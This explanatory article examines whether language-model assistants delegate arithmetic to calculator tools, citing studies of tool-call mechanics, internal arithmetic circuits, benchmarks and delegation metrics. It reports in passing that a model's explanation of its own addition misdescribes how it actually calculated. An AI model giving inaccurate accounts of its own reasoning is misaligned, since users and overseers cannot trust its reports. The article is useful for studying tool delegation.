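# Whether language-model assistants use a calculation tool or invent the number

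## How an assistant arrives at a number

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that answers requests by generating text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a few digits, and the model produces digits the same way it produces words. When someone asks for a figure, a separate program may have calculated the answer, the model may have worked it out in its own text, or the model may have written a number that looks right in the sentence without calculating it.

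A deterministic tool is a program, such as a calculator or an equation solver, that always returns the same result for the same input. Delegation means that the assistant issues an executable call to such a tool instead of producing the result itself. An unaided answer is a result the model produces in its own text without a tool, with or without written reasoning.

The example throughout is an investment of 12,750 at 3.7% a year, compounded yearly for 10 years. Each year multiplies the balance by 1.037, so the final value is 12,750 × 1.037^10. The growth factor is about 1.438095 and the balance about 18,335.71. The problem is easy to set up but tedious to do by hand, and a small error is easy to miss. Simple interest would give 17,467.50 and compounding adds to that, so most people would accept any figure a little above 18,000.

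### A tool call, step by step

The developer's software first sends the model the user's question and a list of tools, with a name, a plain-language description and an input schema for each. For example, *MuSEAgent* (2026), a system for multi-step reasoning over text and images, has a simple calculator. Its description lists the operations it supports (basic arithmetic, exponentiation, parentheses), and it takes one input, a string named `expression`. OpenAI inserts such definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, using a syntax it has trained the model on, according to its developer guide *Function calling*. The model therefore receives a short text description of the calculator but not the code that runs it.

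If the model then uses the tool, it writes a structured request instead of an ordinary sentence. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists the request's fields as an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. For the investment, the input would be `{"expression": "12750 * (1 + 0.037) ** 10"}`. By this point the model has interpreted the question, choosing compound rather than simple interest, writing 3.7% as 0.037 and using 10 as the exponent, but it has not done any arithmetic.

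According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The harness, the software around the model, presents the tools, parses the model's calls, runs them and returns the results. In *MuSEAgent*, the harness checks the expression for unsafe characters and passes it to Python's `eval` function, which computes the value. If the check fails, the harness returns an error message. The harness may belong to the application's developer or to the company that provides the model. Anthropic, for example, runs its own code-execution tool on its own servers.

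Finally, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, with the call and its result added at the end. The model then writes either another call, which repeats the loop, or the answer. Here the result is 18335.7107, so the answer should contain 18,335.71. The model generates these digits like any others, and nothing copies them from the tool's output, so it can still misreport a correct result.

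The format of a calculator call varies between harnesses. In *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025), the model wraps an expression in calculator tags while reasoning, and the output follows inside result tags. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment with a simpler format. The model writes one line that begins with "CALCULATOR:", the harness evaluates the rest of the line, and the value becomes the answer without the model writing a final number. Apart from surrounding whitespace and backticks, the output has to start with that word, so a valid calculator line that follows an introductory sentence doesn't count as a call.

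### The same question with and without a call

The two transcripts below are illustrations, not logs from a real system. In both, the user asks what 12,750 will be worth after 10 years at 3.7% interest, compounded yearly, and the model has access to a calculator.

| | With a call | Without a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call in the log | `calculator`, with the input `12750 * (1 + 0.037) ** 10` | none |
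| Tool result in the log | 18335.7107 | none |
| Final answer | "After 10 years, your investment will be worth 18,335.71." | "After 10 years, your investment will be worth 18,412.36." |

The wrong figure is 76.65 too high, an error of about 0.4%. It has two decimal places and comes in the same confidently worded sentence as the correct one. Anyone who scores transcripts can use the log to tell the two cases apart, but can't do so from the final answers alone. If the model had written out ten yearly balances before its figure, it would still have answered without the tool, but the user would have had some working to check.

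### Why the tool is deterministic and the decision to call it is not

A calculator returns the same value every time it receives the same expression. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tests models with ten simulated tools that share this property. Because the tools' outputs depend only on their inputs, any difference between repeated runs must come from the model.

A deterministic calculator can still return a wrong answer, however. If the model enters 0.37 instead of 0.037, the calculator will return roughly 297,000 every time. The model can also guess the inputs. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* warns that when a user leaves out a required detail, the model might fill it in, and gives the example of a weather request with no location, for which the model supplies New York. If a question about an investment gave no interest rate, the model could presumably guess one and call the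 calculator, which would then do the arithmetic correctly on the guessed rate.

A model's "decision" to call a tool refers only to which tokens come out. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) studies Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in a mode where the first token is either the marker that opens a tool call or the start of ordinary text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it draws one. At a temperature of 1.0, the default for most providers according to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the software draws in proportion to those probabilities. If the marker has a probability of 70%, the model will call the tool in about seven out of ten runs on the same question.

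Developers can set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the most likely token. Even then, repeated runs on hosted models often differ, partly because computer arithmetic with decimals depends on the order of operations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a forum summary of a blog post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which a computer returns 0 for (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20). The main cause, according to the company as quoted by Willison (2025), is that the load on a server varies, which changes how many requests it processes together. This produces tiny numerical differences that occasionally change which token is most likely.

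Engineers can remove this variation by accepting slower inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for its deterministic mode, compared with 61.5% for the earlier version from Thinking Machines Lab. The randomness therefore results from how providers usually run models.

Even a perfectly repeatable model would not be as dependable in deciding to use the calculator as the calculator is in computing, because the decision would still depend on the exact wording of the prompt. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* shows that changing one verb in a request, from "write" to "discuss", can switch a model from a tool call to a direct reply. Those were coding tasks, where the two verbs mean somewhat different requests, so the switch is a less serious fault than it may seem. The calculator receives only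 an expression, so two people who phrase the investment question differently will get the same value from it, provided that the model makes the call for both.

Developers can also take the decision away from the model. OpenAI's interface has a setting that can leave the choice to the model (the default), require at least one call, require a particular tool or rule tools out. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses similar options as its experimental conditions: no tool, the model's own choice and a forced call. When the model chooses, instructions matter, but the official advice offers little help with arithmetic. Anthropic lists situations that suit tools and situations that don't, and neither list mentions calculation. The first covers actions with side effects, fresh data, structured outputs and links to existing systems. The second includes one-off questions with no side effects, which describes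 the investment question well.

### History: calculators and language models, 2021 to 2023

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems with written solutions. The paper's models often got the arithmetic wrong, so the researchers used a script and a second model to add annotations to the training solutions, such as 4*2=8 inside double angle brackets. Models trained on this data wrote their own annotations, and at test time a calculator overwrote the digits after the equals sign. If the calculator failed or timed out, the software skipped the annotation and the model filled in the digits itself. In *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. With OpenAI's Codex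 model, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K, against 65.6% when the same model reasoned and calculated in prose. On a version of the problems with much larger numbers, PAL solved 61.2% and prose reasoning 23.1%. Chen and colleagues found an average gain of around 12% over prose reasoning across maths and finance datasets. One of their examples requires solving a cubic equation to find an interest rate. In both methods the prompt always asked for a program, so the model did not choose between writing one and answering unaided.

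In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide for itself when to call a tool. They had a model of 6.7 billion parameters insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words sufficiently easier to predict. In a sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, for instance, a call to divide 400 by 1,400 helps to predict "29%". They then trained the model on the text with the calls they had kept. On three sets of maths problems, it called the calculator for 97.9% of the examples, partly because it started a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. On a test of factual statements, where the model mostly used a question-answering tool, this rule raised the share of examples with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%. Schick and colleagues also noted that the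 decision was often sensitive to the exact wording of the input. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned to detect when a function was needed and to write the call in a standard format, so developers no longer had to build the mechanism themselves.

### What the user sees

The harness can read the tool call and its result in a log. Some applications let the user read the log too, but users usually see only the final number.

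In *GPT-4 with Calc*, a project of GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, GPT-4 was asked how long something takes to double at 30% growth a year, and it typically gave the wrong answer, 2.53 years. When GPT-4 wrote the calculation as code and Python ran it, the result was 2.64. On a set of 14 financial calculations, GPT-4 got 4 right by itself and 12 with the code. The set is very small and GPT-4 is an old model, so these numbers should not carry much weight today. The two remaining errors still show that running code does not guarantee a correct answer.

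Doctors use formulas to score how ill a patient is, and a doctor who sees only the score cannot tell whether it is correct. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Goodell and colleagues in which ChatGPT, without a tool, gave incorrect answers in about a third of trials across 48 calculation tasks.

If the tool call is recorded, the user can at least check the number. GitHub Next points out that an application can display the code and results next to the answer and keep them for later audit. A record that links a stated number to the source or tool call it came from is called the number's provenance. In the investment example, it would be a single line that anyone could paste into another calculator. Without that record, the user can check 18,412.36 only by redoing the calculation they wanted the assistant to do.

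## How models calculate without a tool, and where they fail

When a model answers without a calculator, it does calculate small sums, but not by the method taught in school. Its method explains much about which sums it gets wrong.

Before a model processes a number, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, and the method varies by model. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models, use one token per digit. Llama-3-8B usually uses one token for up to three digits, so it can write 402 in one step, while the other two need three.

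A model runs once through its layers for every token it writes, so it must finish computing the first digit of an answer before it writes the rest. This is awkward for addition, which people do from right to left, because the model writes from left to right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit is 4 rather than 3 only because 7 + 5 produces a carry, which raises the tens column from 9 to 10 and produces a second carry.

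### Inside the sum 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, when it adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and then worked out how the features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

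The model adds along two parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum. The second handles only the last digits, like an entry in an addition table. For example, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results. If the first path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

This procedure has no separate carrying step, because the estimate of the overall size already includes the 1 that a child would carry from 6 + 9. If that estimate were off by ten, the model would answer 85 or 105, with the last digit still correct.

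When someone asks the model how it got 95, its reply describes the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. The most likely reason is that its training text contains many explanations of addition like this and hardly any descriptions of the two paths. Anthropic cautions in its plain-language summary that people can learn only so much about a model just by talking to it. An explanation written after the answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model calculated. Working written before the answer is more useful, because it is part of the text from which the model produces the answer.

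Studies of other models found similar mixtures of rough and exact information. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. No neuron does the sum, but the right answer usually fits the most patterns. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that the models they studied represent a number partly as positions on several circles, including one that completes a turn every 10 numbers and one every 100. Addition then works like moving the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour dial, nine hours after 6 is 5, the last digit of 15.

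These accounts are fairly consistent, since each describes one part of the process that determines the last digit and another that determines the size of the answer. But they come from different models, none of them large, so some current models may add differently.

### Looking one column ahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) studied how Mistral, Gemma and Llama-3 handle carries. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to recover the digits of a three-digit answer from the model's internal state as it wrote the first digit. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the first digit well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the last digit stayed below 24%, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3, the probes recovered all three digits, as expected, because that model writes all three at once. The researchers concluded that Mistral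 and Gemma look only one column ahead.

They turned this into an exact rule. To write a digit, the model adds up the digits in that column and estimates the carry from t, the sum of the digits in the next column to the right. That next column may also receive a carry, which for k numbers can be anything from 0 to c, where c is 9k/10 rounded down. The carry out of that column is therefore at least t/10 and at most (t + c)/10, both rounded down. If the two limits are equal, the rule uses that value, and otherwise it picks one of them at random. With two numbers, c is 1, so the limits differ only when t is 9. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the rule has an even chance of starting the answer with a 3 instead of a 4.

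Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time. Gemma scored 97.1% without an example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. They call this an almost exact match. But the 97.4% figure treats all 19 possible column sums, from 0 to 18, as equally common, when ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. With random digits, the rule would be right about 95% of the time, so Gemma does somewhat better than it would if it looked only one column ahead.

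Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums with different carry patterns. Mistral and Gemma did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, including when there was a carry. They struggled on the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9, which makes that carry depend on the ones digits. One of those two sets involved no carries (256 + 142 = 398, for example), which rules out the explanation that models simply find carrying hard.

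Models do worse when they have more numbers to add. With four numbers the carry can be as large as 3, and nine of the 37 possible column sums leave it uncertain. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds column could be 2 or 3. The correct carry is 3, which gives a total of 901. The accuracy of all three models, including Llama-3, fell steeply as the count of numbers rose from two to eleven. But these are old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may well look further ahead.

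### The first wrong product

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured the zero-error horizon of a much stronger model, GPT-5.2. He defines this horizon as the largest n for which a model solves every problem up to size n, with the prompt held fixed. For multiplication, the size of a problem is its larger factor. GPT-5.2 had no tools, and the prompt told it to answer with only the integer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

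This was the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2. The other tests below also used models from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may score differently.

A single mistake ends the horizon, so GPT-5.2, with a horizon of 126, may still get most products above 126 right. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, has a horizon of only 42 but gets 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, missing 141 of 9,801. The horizon also varies with the wording of the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts that asked for the same thing. The horizon is the better guide to whether a model has any range without errors, but accuracy better shows how often it errs. Neither measure is enough to tell whether a model needs a calculator for a particular product.

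The wrong answers are often off by a round number. GPT-5.2 was off by exactly 100, and 90% of Qwen2.5-72B's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten no larger than 100, compared with 58% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Sato takes this as a sign that larger models do something like long multiplication internally and make mistakes in carrying. He also finds that how often a product appears in a large collection of web text predicts success to some extent in the smallest model (a rank correlation of 0.27) but hardly at all in the largest (0.04), so the larger models seem to rely less on memorised products.

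That much is plausible, but the errors do not show that the models multiply the way people do. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an exact last digit with an estimate of the answer's size. A model that multiplied in a similar way would also be off by multiples of ten when its estimate was slightly wrong.

### Writing out the steps

Models calculate more accurately when they write intermediate results before the answer. Each result becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it only has to do a little arithmetic at a time. For the investment of 12,750 at 3.7%, it could write 13,221.75 for the first year, 13,710.95 for the second and so on, instead of working out 1.037^10 in one step. Each year's multiplication is still larger than the one GPT-5.2 got wrong, so the model would probably need to split it into smaller products too.

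The drawback is that every step has to be right. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake about 82% of the time, and 50 steps about 36% of the time. Mistakes also carry into later steps. If the third balance is 100 too high, seven more years of interest increase the error to about 129.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested how far models get by written reasoning. Their main task is not arithmetic. The model receives a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to put it into a given order by swapping neighbours, writing out the list after each swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. In another condition, the prompt told the model to call a program that finds the solution. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved between 17% and 42% by written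 reasoning and between 76% and 94% with the solver. The results for GPT-4o show how the gap widens with depth:

| Depth in swaps | Written reasoning | With the solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| over 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The solver solves the entire puzzle, so the model only has to copy two lists into a call and report the result. The remaining failures came from formatting, parsing and copying. Without the solver, a step was more likely to be wrong after a wrong step (8.9%) than after a correct one (3.1%). Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised their scores by about one percentage point.

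Results about swapping items may not carry over to sums. One of the other tasks is closer to arithmetic. It uses chains of additions and multiplications, and only the remainder after division by a million counts. Four models scored 26–40% on it by written reasoning and 88–94% with a solver. Most arithmetic word problems need far fewer steps, and Guo and colleagues say that written reasoning still helps with those.

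Guo and colleagues attribute the decline to the models' architecture, but their explanation is less convincing than their evidence that the decline occurs. In their formula, the chance of an error at step d is ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is a basic error rate, γ is the rate at which errors grow and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier results. For GPT-4o, this is 2% plus 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²), which falls to one half at a depth of about 22. They call the depth at which accuracy drops to one half the deterministic horizon, and report values from 19 to 31 for the twelve models. If the target is 95% instead of 50%, GPT-4o's limit under the formula is only 2.4 steps.

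But Guo and colleagues estimated the constants from the same accuracy curve that the formula then reproduces, so the good fit does not independently confirm the formula. They also prove, under several assumptions, a limit on how much information a model can draw from its earlier text in one step. For GPT-4o, whose specifications they had to guess, the limit is about 18,425 bits, while keeping track of 16 items takes about 44 bits. They accept that this limit does not cause the models' failures, and that no proof connects it to their error formula. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, and found that it becomes more diffuse as the reasoning gets longer. They estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they did not measure what causes the rest.

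They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions, which raised its score on the deeper puzzles by 0.9 points. An architectural ceiling could explain so small a gain, but so could a small model and too little training. The horizons of individual models also call for some caution. Llama-3.3-70B reportedly stays above 50% until a depth of 28 and GPT-4o only until 22, yet on puzzles deeper than 20 Llama has the lower accuracy (24.6%, against 28.3%). Both can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops sharply after 28. GPT-4o did better with the solver at every depth, so the practical result does not depend on these uncertainties.

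### Equations with and without a solver

Some equations have no formula for the solution and have to be solved by repeated approximation, such as Kepler's equation for the position of a satellite, M = E − e sin E, when E is the unknown. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 100 such problems in plain language. In one condition, the models had to give the number directly. In the other, the model wrote the equation and a starting guess x, and a program refined the guess with the Newton–Raphson method, repeatedly replacing x with x − f(x)/f′(x), where f(x) = 0 is the equation to solve. The average error was 100% of the true value in the first condition and 26% in the second.

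Nearly all of this improvement comes from 16 electronics problems, where the average error fell from 510% to 35%. For the other 84 problems, Kodathala and Vunnam's averages for each field imply a fall from about 28% to 24%. Their explanation for the large electronics errors, that the exponential in the diode equation magnifies small errors, is hard to accept. The exponential makes the current very sensitive to the voltage, so the voltage hardly changes with the current, and their sample question asks for the voltage. The answer is about 0.70 volts, which textbooks give as a rule of thumb. A model that is wrong by five times the true value has probably reported the wrong quantity or unit, which better arithmetic would not fix.

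An average error of 26% with the solver is also strange, because Newton–Raphson should be nearly exact if the equation is right and the starting guess is reasonable. Much of the remaining error presumably comes from wrong equations. In thermodynamics, where Kodathala and Vunnam found that models sometimes set up the equation incorrectly, the solver made almost no difference (38.9% without it, 39.0% with it). Their program also stopped as soon as it came within 0.0001 of the known correct answer, which a real user would not have.

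The study found that calculating and setting up a calculation are different skills. Of the six models, Gemini-2.5-Lite had the largest error when it answered directly and the smallest when it only had to write the equation.

### Everyday calculations

*The ORCA Benchmark*, by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, tested five assistants in October 2025 on 500 questions like those people type into online calculators, on topics such as loans, body mass index and unit conversions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 63.0% correctly, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0%, ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. The researchers used the companies' own chat interfaces and do not state whether the assistants could run code, so the scores describe the products as people used them at the time and are not a reliable measure of unaided arithmetic. Most of the team works for Omni Calculator, which supplied the correct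 answers from its own calculators and has an obvious interest in the outcome.

One question was how much $50,000 would be worth after 18 months at 5% a year, compounded weekly. Gemini and Grok gave the correct answer, $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 answered $53,908.65, Claude $53,906.50 and DeepSeek $53,890.45.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the calculator's display exactly after rounding, although an assistant that gave too few decimals got one chance to add more. Herambourg and colleagues attributed 34.7% of all errors to rounding or precision, 33.4% to calculation, 13.4% to a wrong formula and 11.8% to a wrong assumption. Some of the rounding errors are trivial. For a woman who is 5'3" and weighs 180 pounds, Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874 but reported 31.8 instead of 31.9. If all rounding and precision errors counted as correct, Grok's score would rise to about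 77%. But that would be too lenient, because the category also includes DeepSeek's answer to the savings question, which is $1.82 too low.

Some of the calculation errors are real. ChatGPT-5 put the number of ways to draw 6 balls from 76 at 2,265,690,666, when it is 218,618,940. But another apparent error can be explained by an assumption the question leaves open. A 35-year-old has $40,000, saves $500 a month and earns 7% a year until the age of 67. The reference answer is $1,009,919.76, and Grok gave $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to a slip in the growth of the original $40,000, but that slip accounts for less than $50. Grok's figure is exactly what results if each year's $6,000 is added at the start of the year, whereas the reference answer adds it at the end, and the question doesn't specify which to use. A calculator would have returned Grok's figure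 to the cent if Grok had entered the same assumption.

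## Delegation rate and whether the tool was needed

Models get many sums right unaided and fail on others, so it matters both how often an assistant uses its calculator and whether it does so for the sums it would otherwise get wrong.

The delegation rate is the share of calculation tasks on which the assistant makes an executable call to a deterministic tool for the calculation. Few studies report exactly this rate, and the numbers that others report can differ from it a lot.

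### What counts as a call

In a hypothetical log, an assistant with a calculator and a web search receives ten calculation questions. On each of the first four, it makes one calculator call that works, and on the fifth it makes three. On the sixth, it gets an error because the expression it sends to the calculator is missing a bracket. On the seventh, it writes the call into its reply as ordinary text, so the harness never runs it. On the eighth, it searches the web for the answer. It answers the last two without using a tool.

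| What the researcher counts | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Questions with a calculator call that ran | 5 of 10 |
| Questions with a calculator call, including the failed one | 6 of 10 |
| Questions with a call to any tool | 7 of 10 |
| Questions with a call to any tool, or a call written as text | 8 of 10 |
| Calls to any tool, divided by the number of questions | 0.9 |

Only the first row fits the definition of the delegation rate, so the rate is 50%. The last row is the easiest to misread because 0.9 calls per question looks like a rate of 90%.

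Real studies differ in the same ways. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the total number of calls each of six open models made on 2,250 short tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 4,377, or 1.95 per task. It clearly called more than once on many tasks, but the total doesn't show how many tasks it made any calls on. Qwen3-32B made 2,404. The tasks require 2,400 calls in all, because 150 of them take two (a search and then a request for the document) and the rest take one. But a model could also reach that total by skipping some tasks and making extra calls on others.

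The right number of calls also depends on the tool. The investment question can be solved in one call with a calculator that evaluates whole expressions, but it takes ten multiplication calls if adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing are separate tools.

Studying the decision to delegate may not require tool calls that work. *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026) scores that decision against whether the model solves the problem unaided, and records calls without running them. A well-formed call with a useless input therefore counts the same as a good one.

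The measured delegation rate can drop sharply when models write their calls as text. In one condition, Sun and colleagues prompted models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Both Llama models then described the calls they planned to make but almost never produced a valid one. Llama-3.1-8B went from 3,708 calls to 2, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The harness recorded almost no delegation, though someone reading the transcripts might have concluded that the model was constantly trying to delegate.

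Calls to the wrong tool can also inflate a count of how often a model delegates. One of the three tools in Sun and colleagues' calculator only clears the stored result, so calling it adds to the count without calculating anything. In their counting tasks, a model can pick the tool for permutations when the question asks for combinations. For 3 items out of 8, the tool would correctly return 336 permutations, but the answer to the question is 56.

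### A model that never called its tools

Garimella, Srivastava and Sheth (2026), in *Doing Less with More*, tested small models on 1,000 equations from a collection of school word problems. A typical one is 78 × (186 − 172), which equals 1,092. In one condition, the models had to reply with only the number. In the other, they had four tools, one for each basic operation, and the prompt told them to use the tools for every operation. Python's evaluator, the baseline, got all 1,000 right.

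The ranges below cover two temperature settings, 0 and 0.7.

| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools | Calls per equation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | not tested | 98.1–99.9% | 1.22–1.24 |
| Granite4-3B | 92.6–92.9% | 96.5–98.0% | 1.19 |
| Phi4-mini-3.8B | 81.8–82.0% | 63.1–66.3% | 0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 73.1–74.3% | 17.5–21.2% | 1.44–1.73 for both Llama models |
| Llama3.2-1B | 42.5–44.6% | 4.3–8.0% | |

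Phi4-mini supports tool calling but never called a tool, despite the instruction. About 980 of its 1,000 replies were bare numbers, so it answered nearly every equation itself rather than writing tool calls as text. The reason is unclear. Garimella and colleagues ran the model with a single harness, and another might have presented the tools in a way that worked better.

Phi4-mini also did worse with the tools available than without them, although it never called them. The longer prompt with its tool descriptions may have distracted it, but the wording of the instructions also changed, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. Someone looking only at accuracy could easily have blamed the drop on bad tool use.

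The Llama models, by contrast, made 110 to 189 failed calls per 1,000 equations, and after calling the tools they mostly answered in a sentence, which counted as wrong even if the number in it was right. Llama3.2-3B gave a wrong bare number on only 45 to 59 equations with tools, compared with 249 to 261 without. Its accuracy therefore fell from about 74% to about 20% mostly because it didn't follow the required format, and the drop is weak evidence about its arithmetic.

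Only Qwen3.5-4B did what the prompt asked. It averaged 1.236 calls per equation, which matches the average number of operations, and it never gave a wrong number. All its failures were formatting errors. Granite4-3B made slightly fewer calls than there were operations, so it must have done some of the arithmetic itself.

### Tests of whether a tool fits

Some well-known benchmarks measure a different decision, which is whether to call a tool when none of the available ones can answer the question. The *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard* (BFCL), by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), includes irrelevance tests of this kind, and the model passes if it makes no call. For example, a model that is asked the investment question but has only a weather tool should not call it.

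In *When2Call* (2025), Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara test whether a model calls a tool, asks the user for missing details or says that it can't answer the question with the tools it has. If the investment question gave no interest rate, the model should ask for one.

These tests check whether a call makes sense given the available tools and information, not whether the model needed the tool. A model could pass all of them and still call a calculator to add 20 and 20. Sun and colleagues are right that BFCL doesn't compare a model's calls with what it can do unaided, but their claim that BFCL assumes every task requires a tool overlooks the irrelevance tests.

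### Whether the tool was needed

A task needs the tool if the model fails the task without it. Researchers test this by removing the tool and checking the model's answer. This measure, called tool necessity, depends on both the model and the task, so one model can need a calculator for a sum that another can do without one.

Whether a model needs the tool also depends on the test conditions. GPT-5.2 needed a calculator for 127 × 82 when it had to reply with only the integer, but it might not have if the prompt had let it write out the steps. *To Call or Not to Call* limits replies to 512 tokens, so a model can fail a long calculation because it runs out of room. If a model solves a problem without the tool in seven out of ten attempts, a test based on a single attempt has a 30% chance of counting the tool as needed.

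Testing whether a tool was needed also requires actually removing it. When Sun and colleagues left the tools in place and told the six models not to use any, the models still made about 0.6 calls per task on average.

Once researchers know which tasks need the tool, they can check whether the calls fall on those tasks. The targeting gap is

P(call | fails unaided) − P(call | succeeds unaided),

the share of needed tasks on which the assistant calls, minus the share of unneeded tasks on which it calls. Suppose two assistants each get 100 tasks, of which 60 need the tool.

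| | Calls on the 60 tasks that need the tool | Calls on the 40 that don't | Delegation rate | Targeting gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant A | 45 (75%) | 20 (50%) | 65% | 0.25 |
| Assistant B | 60 (100%) | 5 (12.5%) | 65% | 0.875 |

A and B have the same delegation rate, but B is much better at choosing when to call the tool. If every call gives the right answer, B gets all 100 tasks right. A gets 85, because it fails the 15 tasks where it needed the tool but didn't call it.

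B's gap is also the largest possible at this delegation rate, because only 60 tasks need the tool and so at least five of the 65 calls must be unnecessary. The gap is 0 for an assistant that always calls the tool, never calls it, or decides by tossing a coin. The gap is undefined if every task in a test needs the tool or if none does.

The gap weights the two kinds of mistake equally, but users may not. Someone working out a drug dose would probably accept many unnecessary calls to avoid one wrong number. It is therefore best to report both shares as well as the gap.

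### When2Tool

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, When2Tool, to test whether models call tools when they need them. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools and tasks. Five concern the size of a calculation: arithmetic, statistics, combinatorics, matrices and prime numbers. Five concern facts the model may or may not know, and five concern procedures with many steps, such as tracing a program or finding a free slot among many meetings. The last three chain three steps, with each result feeding into the next step.

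Every environment has three levels of difficulty. In the calculator environment, only the size of the numbers and the choice of operations change:

| Level | Size of numbers | Example | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 2 to 40 | 20 + 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 80 to 900 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | 70,563 |
| Hard | a billion to a trillion | (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 | 13,340,252,482,137,117,062,528 |

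These answers are correct, but two of Sun and colleagues' other example answers are wrong. They give the standard deviation of a list of ten numbers as 6.33, but it is 6.20 or 6.53, depending on the definition. They also give the determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix as −17, but it is −36. A program generates the actual tasks, so the mistakes may affect only the examples in the paper.

To check the difficulty levels, six models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families attempted the tasks without tools. On average, they solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

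#### Calls by default

On the test's 2,250 single-step tasks, described earlier, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls when they had tools and no instruction about when to use them. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default, and point out that models call them often even on easy tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. It solves about three quarters of such tasks without tools, so many of those calls were unnecessary.

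Their other example is less convincing. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the easy tasks, but it solves only 37% of them unaided. Most of the "easy" tasks therefore need the tool for this model, and calling it on all of them is reasonable. The totals also don't show which tasks received the calls, so they can't be used to calculate a targeting gap. And they combine calculation with facts and procedures, so they don't show how much the models overuse a calculator.

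#### What the prompts changed

Sun and colleagues tried five kinds of instruction. One required tool use, and the default didn't mention it. The other three told the model to use tools only if necessary, to use them sparingly because they are expensive, or not to use them at all. The researchers also tested each of the five with a request to reason first about whether to use a tool.

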